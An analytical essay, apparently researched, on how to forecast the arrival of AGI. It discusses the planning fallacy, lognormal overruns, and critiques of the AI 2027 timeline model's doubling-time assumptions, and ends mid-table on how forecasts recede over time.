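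The two forecasters replied that they hadn't treated the steps as independent. Each probability assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and they had raised the later ones to account for help from AI progress. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is correct, but the result depends heavily on whether they raised the later ones enough. Their figures average about 58% per step if there are ten steps. At 80% per step the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%.

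The forecasters also disagreed with the critic about whether the list allowed for shortcuts. Their threshold covered nearly all human tasks, including physical ones, and they thought that learning in the real world would be slow. Self-driving cars, for example, have to cover millions of miles because simulations are imperfect. The critic expected AI to automate research first and use the results to learn physical work, and one of the forecasters accepted that this was possible. AGI as defined in this report doesn't require physical skills, so the 0.4% partly reflects the difficulty of tasks outside that definition.

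A careful chain of probabilities is still only one model. A forecaster whose overall probability is 0.4% can give at most 1% weight to a view that puts the chance at 40%. If she gives that view 5% weight and the chain's estimate of 0.4% the rest, her probability rises to 2.4%, most of which comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong.

### Brakes and accelerators in 2026

The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy among the limits that could soon slow the growth of AI. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. Epoch AI estimates the size of one such slowdown, a five-year delay to a trillion-dollar cluster.

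A forecaster who already assumes that computing power will grow more slowly after 2030 has accounted for these limits. If she adds a few more years for "obstacles", they should be different ones, or she will count the same limits twice.

The main accelerator is AI's contribution to AI research, and forecasters disagree about how large it is now. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* collects several estimates of how much faster AI makes software engineers. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because engineers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in an April 2026 survey, and Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

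His simplest forecast assumes that the part of this factor above 1 doubles every five months, and that AI could replace all of a company's programmers once the factor reaches 20. If the factor is now 2, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings.

| Present speed-up factor | Basis | Doublings to reach 20 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR study, low end | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
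| 1.2 | METR study, high end | 6.6 | spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Estimates of how much AI helps today range from 4% to 300%, but this 75-fold disagreement moves the date by less than three years because the assumed growth is so fast. The doubling time matters at least as much. The Anthropic surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

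Faster coding may not speed up research by the same factor. Cotra said in 2023 that an AI that seemed to do an engineer's job wouldn't make progress ten times faster at first, because companies would have to reorganise their work around it. Halstead has since suggested that engineers need AI to be trustworthy as well as technically skilled, and that the trend in the table will flatten if trustworthiness improves more slowly than skill.

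Halstead's list of things missing from the model is a small test of the claim that omissions usually mean delay. The trust problem points to a later date, but two other items point to an earlier one. Preliminary tests put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at judging which experiments are worth running, and he expected more investment in computing than the model assumed. So the omissions he could name pointed, on balance, to an earlier date, though he expected the ones he couldn't name to point to a later one.

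The forecasters had known about the accelerator for years, but by November the 1.7-fold speed-up estimated at Anthropic had shown that it was stronger than they expected.

Forecasters disagree about how far such a speed-up should move the date of AGI. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 50%, 20% and 6%, respectively. In a scenario where AI assistants had reportedly doubled the productivity of researchers at the leading companies by late 2025, their figures rose to 90%, 75% and 30%. Erdil's probability grew fivefold, but he still thought AGI would probably take longer.

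Governments could also slow AGI's arrival. The AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns, and Kokotajlo said in 2023 that he had assumed they would delay AGI by no more than a year. Cotra expected delays by default, because any sufficiently important technology attracts more people with a say in it, more worry about bad publicity and more regulation.

If she is right, governments are more likely to impose a slowdown when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance that governments impose one long enough to delay it beyond then. If the two are unrelated, the chance of AGI within ten years falls to 40%. If governments act only in cases where AGI would otherwise arrive within ten years, it falls to 30%.

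## Hofstadter's law and the planning fallacy

People who expect unnamed obstacles to delay AGI often cite Hofstadter's law, which the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that a complex task always takes longer than you expect, "even when you take into account Hofstadter's law". His example was computer chess. In its early days, people guessed that a machine would be world champion in ten years, but ten years later, that still seemed more than ten years away.

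The end of the chess story fits the law less neatly. Hofstadter guessed in the same book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion in February 1996 and a match in 1997. After the first win, Hofstadter said he no longer believed that chess required thought. Early enthusiasts had expected a champion program much too soon, but anyone who assumed that general intelligence had to come first would have predicted it much too late.

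A forecaster who takes the law literally can't settle on any date. If she expects AGI in 10 years and adds 50%, she gets 15. The law applies to 15 as well, so she moves to 22.5, then to almost 34, and so on indefinitely. The law is a useful warning that people correct too little, but it doesn't specify how much to correct.

The planning fallacy, a narrower idea, is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier schedules. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*, having seen it in scientists and writers. Planners focus on the details of the current project and ignore how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. If ten such problems each have an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but planners treat each as unlikely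 and overlook the combined risk.

Kahneman and Tversky also had an explanation for the second half of Hofstadter's law. Planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little, because they start from their first estimate and stop too close to it. It is better to ask how long similar projects usually take.

It is hard to find past projects similar to AGI. Kahneman and Tversky considered some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases. The closest thing to a record for AGI is Davidson's list of past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from the Dartmouth conference gives 2031, earlier than many forecasters' medians. The list leaves out failures, so 2031 isn't a serious forecast, but looking at similar projects doesn't always produce a later date.

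### Theses, opera houses and software

The best-known measurements of the planning fallacy come from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average, the students predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, 1.64 times as long. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they gave as their best estimate.

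The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within the time they had predicted.

A later experiment in the same paper removed the bias. Students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and some first had to work out how their record on past assignments applied to this one. Those students' predictions were no longer too early on average. Students who only recalled their record were as optimistic as before. But the corrected predictions missed by as much as the others, because they were too late about as often as too early.

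*Backward planning*, a later paper on predicted finishing times, lists studies that found the same underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and office work. The underestimation also occurs in large public projects, and Buehler and colleagues open their paper with some famous examples.

| Project | Planned time | Actual time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway to Canada's west coast, promised in 1871 | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
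| Sydney Opera House, planned in 1957 | 6 years | 16 years | 2.7 |
| Retractable roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium, announced in 1969 | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 |

People remember these cases because they went so badly. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford's business school, has studied large projects more systematically. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists how much planners should add to a budget to correct for optimism. The figure is 4–51% for buildings and 10–200% for IT systems. These corrections are for cost, not time, and the IT range, the closest to AI research, runs from a minor adjustment to a tripling of the budget.

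Part of the optimism in such projects is deliberate. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises Flyvbjerg's view that managers underestimate costs on purpose so that their project wins funding over its rivals, and that contractors do it to sell their services. The head of an AI company who is raising money has a similar motive to promise AGI soon. An independent forecaster has no budget to get approved, so she shouldn't apply these corrections in full to her own date. But dishonesty can't explain all of the optimism. Kahneman and Tversky noted that planners often underestimate even when they are penalised for it.

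### Forecasting other people's work

Most AGI forecasters aren't building AGI. Buehler and colleagues tested whether people are also too optimistic about other people's work. They asked 123 students to predict when another student would finish the computer assignment. Each observer knew the deadline and the other student's own prediction. Some also read that student's plans, some read about past assignments, and some read both.

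| | Predicted time | Actual time | Average miss, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students doing the assignment | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Observers | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days |

The observers were too pessimistic and no more accurate than the students doing the work. The difference between the two groups' average errors was small enough to be due to chance.

The notes that people wrote while predicting suggest why. About 93% of the students doing the assignment mentioned their plans, but only 10% mentioned anything that might go wrong. Observers were roughly four times as likely to mention possible problems. Even observers who saw only the other student's plans predicted 8.0 days.

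A researcher forecasting when her own laboratory will reach AGI resembles the students doing the assignment, while an economist on an expert panel resembles the observers. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken, and many AGI forecasters try to be that outsider.

An outsider who writes a scenario in which companies solve one problem after another is planning on the companies' behalf, as an insider would. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra suspected Kokotajlo of this. She thought he was moving from seeing how AGI could be built to expecting it within a few years, and she said this kind of reasoning had been a poor guide to self-driving cars. Kokotajlo was also partly an insider, since he was then working on AI capabilities at OpenAI. He admitted that he had wrongly assumed at least one laboratory would enthusiastically pursue the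 fastest route to AGI, and he attributed this partly to the planning fallacy. He thought correcting the mistake delayed his forecast by a few years.

The observers' pessimism may not carry over to AGI either. The students finished this assignment earlier than they said they had finished similar ones, so observers who relied on those reports guessed too late. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to guess too early whenever a task takes longer than past ones did. An outsider who judges AGI by the pace of earlier AI research will guess too late if research is speeding up, and too early if the last stage is unusually hard. Unlike AGI, the assignment also had a deadline one or two weeks away, which limited how late anyone could be.

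### Late on average without being biased

Tasks can overrun on average even when the forecaster isn't too optimistic. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, suggested that software developers estimate the median time for a task quite well and that overruns come from the shape of the distribution of completion times. Suppose a task is estimated at one week and is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The estimate is the median, but the average is 1.17 weeks. A task can overrun by any amount but can't finish early by more than its whole estimate.

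His model assumes that the ratio of actual to estimated time is lognormally distributed with a median of 1. The mean ratio is then e^(sigma²/2), where sigma is the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm, so it rises with uncertainty even though the median ratio stays at 1.

| Sigma | Median ratio | Average ratio | Ratio that 1 task in 100 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 10.2 |
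| 2 | 1 | 7.39 | 105 |

In a set of real estimates that Bernhardsson found online, the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1 and the average was 1.81. In his lognormal model, that average corresponds to a sigma of about 1.1, roughly the sigma of the early half of Ord's timeline.

Plans with several steps run late even if the planner uses each step's median length rather than its most likely length. Three tasks with a median of one week each and a sigma of 1 have a combined median of almost four weeks, so a planner who allows three weeks underestimates the project's median length even though the estimate for each task is unbiased.

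Bernhardsson warned that he had used only one dataset, left out tasks estimated at seven hours or less, and treated tasks as independent. When he fitted a curve with heavier tails, the average overrun was infinite, which he loosely took to mean that some tasks are practically impossible.

An AGI forecaster therefore has to distinguish an overrun in the mean from an overrun in the median. Someone with a median of 15 years and a sigma of 1 has a mean of almost 25 years. If many such forecasters made well-calibrated predictions about many technologies, the technologies would take 65% longer than the median forecasts on average, even though half would arrive early. A forecaster who saw only that average might multiply her median by 1.65, which would cut her ten-year chance from 34% to 18% to correct a bias she didn't have.

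Only 30% of the thesis students finished by their best estimate, so if they meant it as a median, they were clearly too optimistic. But people often give the most likely date, the mode, when asked for a best guess. If completion times are lognormal, the chance of finishing by the mode is Φ(−sigma), which is 30% when sigma is 0.53. Unbiased students who reported the mode would then take, on average, 1.53 times as long as predicted, close to the measured 1.64.

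That can't explain the worst-case dates. Nearly all the students should have met those dates, but fewer than half did, so they were overconfident about how late they might finish, whatever they meant by a best estimate.

### Adding years or multiplying

In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how to adjust a forecast for Hofstadter's law. Cotra told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense to her but that his timetable left little room for the law. Erdil said the same about hers. Kokotajlo thought the other two were applying the law as a multiplier even to forecasts of decades, while he would do something more like adding three years. Erdil agreed that he would multiply, for AGI or anything else, and thought adding a fixed number of years was a bad method unless there was a strong reason specific to the field.

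Kokotajlo's reason was that the law is basically the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts based on an imagined series of steps but not those that extend a measured trend. Nobody halves the slope of exponential improvement in computer chips or solar power to allow for Hofstadter's law. He argued that short AGI scenarios are based on imagined steps while long ones mostly extrapolate, so only the short ones need a multiplier. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, two years away, and had doubled those two years to reach his median of 2027. He found it very implausible that he should add something like 15 years.

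For a forecast of three years, doubling it and adding three years give the same answer. Doubling is the milder correction for Kokotajlo's two-year scenario, since it gives four years instead of five. For a median of 15 years, doubling gives 30 years and adding three years gives only 18.

Adding three years makes sense if only part of a forecast consists of planned steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks computing power will take 12 years to reach the necessary level on its present trend, and engineers will then need three years to build AGI with it. If she doubles only the engineering time, her forecast goes from 15 years to 18. People who disagree about whether to add or multiply are then disagreeing about how much of the 15 years is engineering.

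Software estimates give Erdil some support. *Task estimation*, a practitioner's article, found that the ratio of actual to estimated time in another set of developers' estimates had the same lognormal distribution for long estimates as for short ones. Errors therefore grew in proportion to the length of the task, as a multiplier requires. But the tasks were steps that developers had planned, so this is weak evidence about trends.

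Erdil had a better counterexample to the idea that trends are safe. According to a second-hand account he relied on, the roboticist Hans Moravec used growth in computing power to predict in 1988 that AI would be comparable to the human brain by about 2010. Cotra thought this forecast was looking very good. Erdil pointed out that if AGI came around 2037, as she then expected, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22, more than twice as long as forecast. Even if AGI arrives in 2028, the wait will have been 1.8 times as long as forecast.

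Computing power can grow on schedule while a forecaster is wrong about how much of it AGI needs, so Moravec's case doesn't mean that forecasters should halve the slope of a trend. Forecasters have to judge how a measured trend relates to AGI, and Kokotajlo's argument gives no reason to trust that judgement more than an imagined step. They can also overestimate how much computing power AGI needs.

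In 2025 Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the start-up behind Google Docs, used Hofstadter's law against *AI 2027*. The law can fairly be applied to the scenario even under Kokotajlo's rule, because it tells a story step by step, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. But *AI 2027* had presented its story as a fast case. Doubling the wait until Kokotajlo's median of 2028 gives 2031, close to the end-of-2030 median he held by January 2026. By November, though, his group's forecast for a similar threshold was back to around the start of 2028.

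### A later median and a wider spread

Allowing for Hofstadter's law and being less certain are separate changes to a forecast, though many people treat them as the same advice. Kahneman and Tversky correct the best guess by moving it towards the average for similar cases, and separately correct the confidence interval by widening it towards the interval for those cases.

Their correction to the best guess depends on how well the forecaster can predict this sort of thing, which they measure by the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the correlation is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. The same rule raises an estimate that starts below the average. A forecaster whose date for AGI is later than the average for comparable achievements should move it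 earlier.

The correction to the interval can be large. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time instead of 2%. On a bell curve, a forecaster whose 98% ranges miss 25% of the time would have to double the standard deviation to bring the misses down to 2%. For a lognormal timeline, that means doubling sigma. Telling people to widen their ranges did little good. Weather forecasters didn't have the problem, because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn whether it was right, which AGI forecasters can't do.

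A forecaster with a median of 15 years and a sigma of 0.5 gives AGI a 21% chance of arriving within ten years. If she doubles sigma to 1, as the survey results suggest, the chance rises to 34%. Moving her median later lowers it again.

| Correction to the median | New median | Ten-year chance, sigma still 0.5 | Ten-year chance, sigma 1 | Three-year chance, sigma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 21% | 34% | 5% |
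| Add three years | 18 years | 12% | 28% | 4% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 22.5 years | 5% | 21% | 2% |
| Multiply by 1.64, as for the theses | 24.6 years | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| Double | 30 years | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| Multiply by 0.8, as for the observers | 12 years | 36% | 43% | 8% |

With Kokotajlo's three years, the forecaster who corrects both the median and the spread ends up with a higher ten-year probability than she started with. With a doubling, she ends up with a lower one. The break-even multiplier is 1.5, and in general it is

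(median / horizon)^(new sigma / old sigma − 1).

The median is 1.5 times the horizon and sigma doubles, so the exponent is 1 and the break-even factor is 1.5. The thesis students' overrun of 1.64 is just above that, and Flyvbjerg's corrections for IT projects fall on both sides of it. If the forecaster errs as the observers did, she should shorten her median, and the shorter median and larger sigma both raise her ten-year probability.

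If her sigma is already 1 and she widens it to 1.5, the break-even multiplier is only 1.22. Kokotajlo's three years then almost exactly cancel the widening, and her ten-year chance rises from 34% to 35%.

For a three-year horizon, the formula gives a break-even multiplier of 5 when sigma doubles from 0.5 to 1. She would have to move her median from 15 years to 75 to cancel the effect of the wider uncertainty. The corrections in the table are all much smaller, so every forecast in its last column is well above her original 0.1% chance of AGI within three years.

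For someone whose median forecast is 3 years, widening the distribution and moving the median later both lower the probability of AGI within ten years. Doubling the median to 6 years and sigma from 0.5 to 1 lowers that probability from 99% to 70%.

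## Wide input ranges in the AI 2027 timeline model

So far the forecaster has set the median and width of her timeline directly. She can instead build a model of AI progress, give each input a range and calculate the dates from those ranges. Widening a range out of caution can then produce a large chance that AGI arrives early.

The model behind *AI 2027* is a good example because its code is public and two outsiders examined it closely. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses it to estimate when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. This threshold is narrower than AGI because it covers only coding.

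For each simulation, the program draws a value for every uncertain input, usually from a lognormal distribution, and calculates one date. The dates from thousands of simulations make up the forecast.

### From task length to a date

METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time they take skilled people. The term is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. The simpler of the timeline model's two methods extends the trend in time horizons.

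1. Start from a task length of 15 minutes.
2. Choose the length a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten working years, or 20,000 hours, partly because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work. That is about 16 doublings away.
3. Choose how long a doubling takes. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months.
4. Decide whether the pace changes. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays the same, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. If the doublings shrink, they take 37 months instead of 73.
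5. Add four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have new models before the public does.
6. Allow for AI's help with research. The model assumes that this help speeds up work on algorithms 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold by the end, and that algorithms account for half of all progress. This cuts the wait almost in half.

With every input at its central value, the model's result is September 2028 if the doubling time stays constant and January 2027 if it shrinks, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland's median in the full simulation was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

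Lifland put more weight on a more complex method. It starts from the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Task length then has to grow from about two and a half hours to about 90 hours, or roughly five doublings. The model then adds six more gaps, such as handling very large codebases and working from vague instructions.

The last of these gaps covers unknown unknowns. Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months. The gap can't be negative, so it can only delay the date. Lifland's median date by this method was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032.

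### A doubling time between two weeks and 18 months

The elaborate method needs a doubling time for the five doublings after RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for today's doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. For the later stage, they shortened the estimated doubling time because the trend might speed up and because extending METR's trend would overshoot the skills this stage requires. They also widened the interval because RE-Bench covers only a small part of the tasks METR used to measure the trend. The resulting interval was 0.5 to 18 months.

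For a lognormal, those two numbers fix the whole curve. The 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, so

median = √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months,

sigma = ln(18/0.5) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 1.4,

mean = 3 × e^(1.4²/2) ≈ 8 months,

mode = 3 × e^(−1.4²) ≈ 0.4 months.

The original interval has a median of 4.7 months, a mean of 5.4 and a sigma of 0.5. The change therefore made the average doubling time longer but very fast doublings much more likely.

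Peter Johnson, a reader who had been testing the model's code, objected that uncertainty was now producing the early dates. He argued that the most likely doubling time was under two weeks only because the probability distribution was so wide, and that no estimate of the growth rate supported it. He compared this to increasing the random noise in a model of share prices and then concluding that some companies' shares are about to soar.

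The size of the effect depends on what stays fixed when the interval narrows. This table gives the chance that AI completes the five doublings within a given time, not counting any speed-up from AI's help with research.

| Doubling time | 80% interval, months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original range: median 4.7, sigma 0.5 | 2.5–9 | 0.3% | 9% | 51% |
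| Range used: median 3, sigma 1.4 | 0.5–18 | 26% | 44% | 63% |
| Same median of 3, sigma 0.5 | 1.6–5.7 | 3% | 33% | 83% |
| Same mean of 8, sigma 0.5 | 3.7–13.3 | under 0.1% | 2% | 22% |

Shortening the median doubling time from 4.7 to 3 months raises the six-month chance only from 0.3% to 3%. The extra width then raises it to 26%. Over 24 months, the extra width lowers the chance from 83% to 63%, because most simulations with a three-month doubling time would have finished by then anyway.

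Johnson's comparison widened the range while keeping the mean fixed, which lowers the median from 7 months to 3. But the mean is a poor quantity to hold fixed, because the slowest 10% of draws contribute more than half of it, and because Lifland and Jurkovic didn't start from a belief that the average doubling would take eight months.

Even with the median fixed, the fast end of the model's range of doubling times is hard to justify. The shortest doubling time the forecasters cited from any measured trend was 2.5 months, and their distribution gives a 45% chance of a shorter one. They expected some acceleration, but they combined their reasons for the range by intuition.

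Johnson at first blamed the lognormal itself and recommended an inverse Gaussian, another right-skewed curve. Lifland plotted the original 2.5-to-9-month distribution against an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance and found them very similar. Johnson then limited the complaint to the wider distribution, where the matching inverse Gaussian has a mean about six times its shape parameter. Johnson said that ratio should be far below 2.9 for a process of repeated doubling.

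Johnson agreed, though, that the matching curve's 10th and 90th percentiles, 0.44 and 18.7 months, were close to the model's. Its median is about 2.1 months, so using it instead would make a typical doubling slightly faster. The dispute is therefore about how wide the range is, whichever curve is used. Johnson also said that keeping the median but cutting off the fastest doublings would make a date before 2030 more believable.

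### Growth that reaches infinity

The early dates have another cause, which has little to do with wide inputs. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings starting from a doubling time of T take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

If the first doubling of AI's task length takes T months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes at most 10T months. With a T of 4.5 months, task length becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, even before the model allows for AI's help with research. The starting task length hardly affects this date.

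| Task length at the start | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 55 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Johnson ran tests like these on the model's code. Changing the starting length about a millionfold, from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, barely changed the results of the simulations with shrinking doublings. When a tester started the whole model at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland pointed out that this was a large shift in the median, and Johnson replied that it came from the other simulations, while the 40 to 45% with shrinking doublings largely determined the published median.

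Shrinking doubling times also remove much of the effect of uncertainty in other inputs. Lifland's 80% interval for the task length a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. If every doubling takes the same time, AI reaches the two ends of that interval about 62 months apart. If each doubling is faster than the last, the gap is only 13 months. In contrast, shrinking doubling times don't reduce the effect of uncertainty about the doubling time itself. The interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time puts infinite task length between 25 and 90 months away.

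Shrinking doublings matter mainly in the simple method, where they cut the wait over 16 doublings from 73 months to 37. In the elaborate method, they cut the wait over five doublings only from 15 months to 12, while the wide range for the doubling time multiplies the six-month chance about eightfold. Most of Johnson's objection to the wide range would therefore stand without the shrinking doublings.

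### Lifland's replies and titotal's critique

Lifland conceded that the model was probably wrong to give AI with a 15-nanosecond task length a 10% chance of becoming a superhuman coder within a year. The model shortened doubling times based on the present date, when it should have done so based on how capable AI already was. Lifland also agreed that the write-up should have made this assumption more prominent.

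In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland later defended the assumption itself, arguing that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length. It could reach that with finite computing power only if doublings eventually became easier. Long tasks also draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than going from one minute to two. Anyone who lowers the starting task length should also lengthen the first doubling time, which moves the whole curve later.

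These arguments give little indication of when the shortening begins. Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of doublings without checking the implications of his numbers. His estimates suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for tasks lasting hours to weeks, and about 30% easier for tasks lasting weeks to years. By these estimates, the model's 10% was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

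The broadest criticism came in June 2025 from the forum author titotal, a computational physicist, who argued that long tasks might be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer examples of them to train on. The data couldn't settle the matter. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's measurements almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite task length and the other a task length of a few months. The model also assumed that each doubling of task length takes exactly 10% less time than the last, with no range around that figure. At 5%, task length becomes infinite in 90 months instead of 45, and at 20% in about 22.

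Run backwards, the model implied that AI was making research in 2025 about two thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30%. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the speed-up between the start and the superhuman coder. Halfway between the two, the code used a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, when the simple method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of that shift came from accounting for research getting harder as it advances. Two of the changes only widened inputs. Giving the shrinkage a range moved the median one month later, and giving software's share of progress a range moved it three months later. The extra uncertainty in those inputs didn't bring the median forward, but widening an input can add early arrivals even when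 the median barely moves.

The revisions and the bug fix together moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal rejected the model's early dates but also argued that its wide distributions severely underestimate the real uncertainty, and recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that this advice is hard to interpret, because extreme uncertainty could mean giving AGI the same chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI company executives who expect it within a few years.

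### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project announced a five-year delay in its forecast because it had replaced this model with a new one, the AI Futures Model. About two of those years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives, and about one came from slower growth in computing power and staff. The new model gave only a 9% chance of arrival before the old simple method's median.

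The new model still lets doublings get easier, but the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to the previous one's now has its own distribution, with a median of 0.92 in Lifland's version. The date is very sensitive to this ratio. With the old model's central values, a ratio of 0.9 gives 37 months, a ratio of 1 gives 73 and a ratio of 1.1 gives 168. If this were the only uncertain input, widening it around its median would not change the median date but would make both early and late arrivals more likely.

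Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the ratio could move the date of an automated coder, a related threshold, from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reported that setting the ratio to 1 and keeping his other inputs the same delayed his date by five years, to 2034.

Early arrivals in the new model come disproportionately from simulations with extreme inputs. After AI takes over research completely, each doubling of its speed-up can take more or less time than the last. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Some inputs speed up progress both before and after that point, and the group deliberately correlated others. Narrower input ranges would therefore remove a larger share of early arrivals than of arrivals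 in general.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative that Kwa built with eight adjustable numbers instead of 33. It leaves out task length and the assumption that each doubling of task length takes less time than the last. The share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as computing power and algorithms improve, and people do the rest. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, so the research goes twice as fast.

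Kwa gave each input a triangular distribution, which has a lowest and a highest possible value, so a doubling time of two weeks can't occur in a simulation unless the chosen range includes it. The median date for AI doing 99% of AI research was 2032, about the same as the larger model's median for a superhuman coder, and most simulations reached 99% by the mid-2030s.

Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours and put little weight on the exact date. A commenter thought it gave an implausibly high probability that AI would do 99% of the research before 2040. The limits on the model's inputs had excluded both very early and very late dates.

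## Which way past forecasts have erred

A forecaster deciding how much time to add for unnamed obstacles can look at how earlier AI forecasts turned out. If unknown factors mostly cause delay, most of the AI developments that surprised forecasters should have arrived later than predicted. Many did, but the direction of the error has depended on the decade and on what people were forecasting.

### Dates that passed without AGI

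The oldest forecasts were too early, which supports the sceptics. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Moravec predicted AI comparable to the human brain in about 2010, and that date has also passed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts most often predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and the experts' predictions looked no different from those that had already failed.

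The writer Charles Platt noticed that people tend to forecast transformative AI for about 30 years after whatever year they are speaking in, a pattern now known as Platt's law. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that 30 years is attractive because it is within the audience's lifetime but probably after the forecaster's career, and distant enough that nobody will ask which current line of research could produce a breakthrough in time.

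These misses can't show that AGI forecasts are too early on the whole, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can fail. A 1965 forecast that AGI would take 200 years may turn out to be badly wrong, but nobody can judge it until AGI exists.

A missed date is also weak evidence against a forecaster who was very unsure. If Simon's twenty years had been the median of a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 would be 13%, compared with about 1% for a sigma of 0.5. For Moravec's 22 years, the corresponding figures are 29% and 14%.

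### Why an honest forecast recedes

Even a forecaster who makes no mistake will usually move her date later as years pass without AGI. Each year that passes removes the probability she had put on it, and she has to spread that probability over the years that remain. If F(t) was her original chance of AGI within t years, and s years have gone by without it, her new chance of arrival by year t is

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

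A lognormal with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1 gives a 36% chance of AGI within seven years. If seven years pass without AGI, 64% of the original probability remains. The new median is the year when the original curve reaches 36% plus half of that 64%, or 68%, which is year 16. With a sigma of 0.5, the new median would be year 11.6.

| Years passed without AGI | Median at sigma 0.5 | Median at sigma 1 | Median at sigma 1.5 |
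|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
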